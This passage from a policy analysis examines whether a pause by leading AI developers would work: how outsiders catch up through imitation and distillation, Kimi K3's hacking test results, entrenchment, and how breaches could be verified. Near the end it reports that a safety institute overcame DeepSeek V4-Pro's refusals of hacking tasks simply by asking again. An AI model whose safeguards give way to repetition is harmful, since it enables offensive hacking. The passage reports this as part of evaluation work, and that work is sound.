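The table assumes that outsiders can progress without the leaders' help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. One way is to imitate ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Another is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The author, Anson Ho, thinks distillation might reduce the computing power a developer needs several times over, but he calls the evidence patchy and doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

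If a pause deprived outsiders of enough help to halve their speed from the first day, they would need eight months to catch up instead of four. A six-month pause would then gain the full six months and leave the members one month ahead, and a 12-month pause would gain eight months.

However, the leaders' existing models would remain on sale, so outsiders could keep copying them and would slow down only when they had little left to copy. They would still catch up after four months, but by the end of a 12-month pause they would be four months ahead instead of eight. So their dependence on copying might not delay a model as dangerous as today's best, though it would delay much more dangerous ones.

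Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides some evidence. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous hacking skills, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly tested other skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart then tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent. The American models achieved the most severe kind of attack on 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

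The Decoder suggests an explanation. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few hacking answers to copy. If this is right, a leading developer can lengthen its lead in a dangerous skill by controlling access to it, without an agreement and without stopping its training. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have concentrated on other skills.

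Leaders could go further and agree to keep new models off the market so that outsiders could not learn from them. This would make the pause more effective, but partly by depriving competitors of a resource, so an authority would have good reason to see the agreement as an attempt to exclude them.

### Would a slowdown entrench the incumbents?

Developers outside the leading group, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, could object that a slowdown would lock in the present ranking. That would depend on the commitment's terms. If every developer may increase its training compute by at most 50% a year, a leader that starts with 100 units can reach 225 after two years, while a smaller rival that starts with ten can reach only 22.5. The rival cannot catch up even if investors offer it more money. Likewise, under a cap on the pace of capability gains, a developer that is four months behind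 would stay four months behind.

A conditional pause can let a smaller developer catch up, because the leaders reach the threshold first and stop there while it keeps going. The smaller developer would have more reason to complain about the test the leaders chose, or about expensive safeguards that only the leaders could afford, than about the pause itself.

The Commission partly answers this objection in a footnote to its washing-machine example, where it observes that low coverage limits the harm to competition as well as the benefit, for essentially the same reasons. If Mistral stays outside a pause, customers who do not want to wait can buy from Mistral. Mistral could benefit from the leaders' restraint, and the danger of entrenchment comes mainly from agreements that bind everyone.

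This reply is a problem for the leaders, because competitors strong enough to protect customers may also be strong enough to defeat the pause. The leaders could answer that most customers do not need the most capable models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An outsider could therefore keep the everyday market competitive while remaining far from the dangerous threshold. But this would not help a laboratory that needs the best model for its research, so some harm to competition would remain.

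Members that were losing customers would also be tempted to pressure outsiders to join. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI developers. An agreement to refuse computing power to companies that had not signed would restrict competition far more than the pause itself, and would need its own justification.

### Secret breaches

A member that secretly keeps training can do more damage than a developer that openly stays outside, because the other members rely on its promise. Adding members improves coverage but lowers the chance that everyone complies. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that nobody cheats is 66 per cent with four members and 35 per cent with ten.

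How much the members can verify depends on what they have promised.

| Promise | What an evaluator has to see | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run | Records of what each group of chips is doing | Many smaller runs, or a run on rented chips |
| No experiments to increase capability | Research plans, code and results | Capability work presented as safety research |
| No internal use of a new model | Records of who uses the model and for what | Copies outside the monitored systems |

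The first promise is the easiest to check, since a large run occupies many chips for weeks or months. But Ho points out that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not final training runs. Members could obey a six-month ban on large runs, use the time to improve their methods and then train a much stronger model than they could have at the start. The ban would then have delayed dangerous capabilities by less than six months.

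A ban on experiments would close this gap, but it would be hard to enforce and might slow the research that the pause was meant to allow. Evaluators would have to read each company's research plans and would often struggle to judge them, because a researcher who wants to learn how to detect deception may first have to train a model that deceives.

Checking compliance with a stricter promise requires more commercially sensitive evidence. Rivals could tell from raw chip records how large a competitor's next model is and roughly when it will be ready, so an embedded evaluator should report only that no run exceeded the limit. Reporting a breach is harder, because the accused company will dispute it and the others will want to see the proof. The agreement could provide for an independent arbitrator to review the records, so that rivals would learn the verdict without seeing the evidence.

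### Expiry dates and exit clauses

A fixed expiry date shows that the members intend to compete again, but they have to guess how long the pause will remain useful. If they choose six months and outsiders catch up in four, the restriction lasts two months too long.

An exit clause tied to outsiders' progress would solve this. It might read: "Any party may resume training once the evaluators find that a model from a developer outside this agreement succeeds at more than half of the agreed hacking tasks." The members would then restrict competition only while their restraint was delaying the arrival of models with that level of hacking ability. The clause should let each member decide alone whether to resume, since a joint decision would require them to discuss their release plans.

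The test must measure the danger that justifies the pause. If the clause had relied on general benchmarks, Kimi K3's scores might have ended a pause in July, even though the model was still far behind in attacking software.

Timing is harder, because a developer that resumes cannot catch up immediately. Ho assumes, for illustration, that a training run takes three months. If the members resume only when an outsider catches up with them, the outsider will lead for about three months. To avoid that, the members would have to resume three months earlier, which leaves a pause of one month if outsiders need four months to catch up, or six months if they need nine.

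Being overtaken is mainly the developers' problem, so an authority should accept the earlier trigger only if the outsider's lead would also endanger the public. The developers have some evidence that it would. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

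An exit clause would also let the least careful outsider decide when the pause ends, and members that expect an early end may hesitate to start expensive safety work. If the developers thought a safeguard would take a year to build but outsiders would catch up in four months, they would have to explain what they expected to finish before then.
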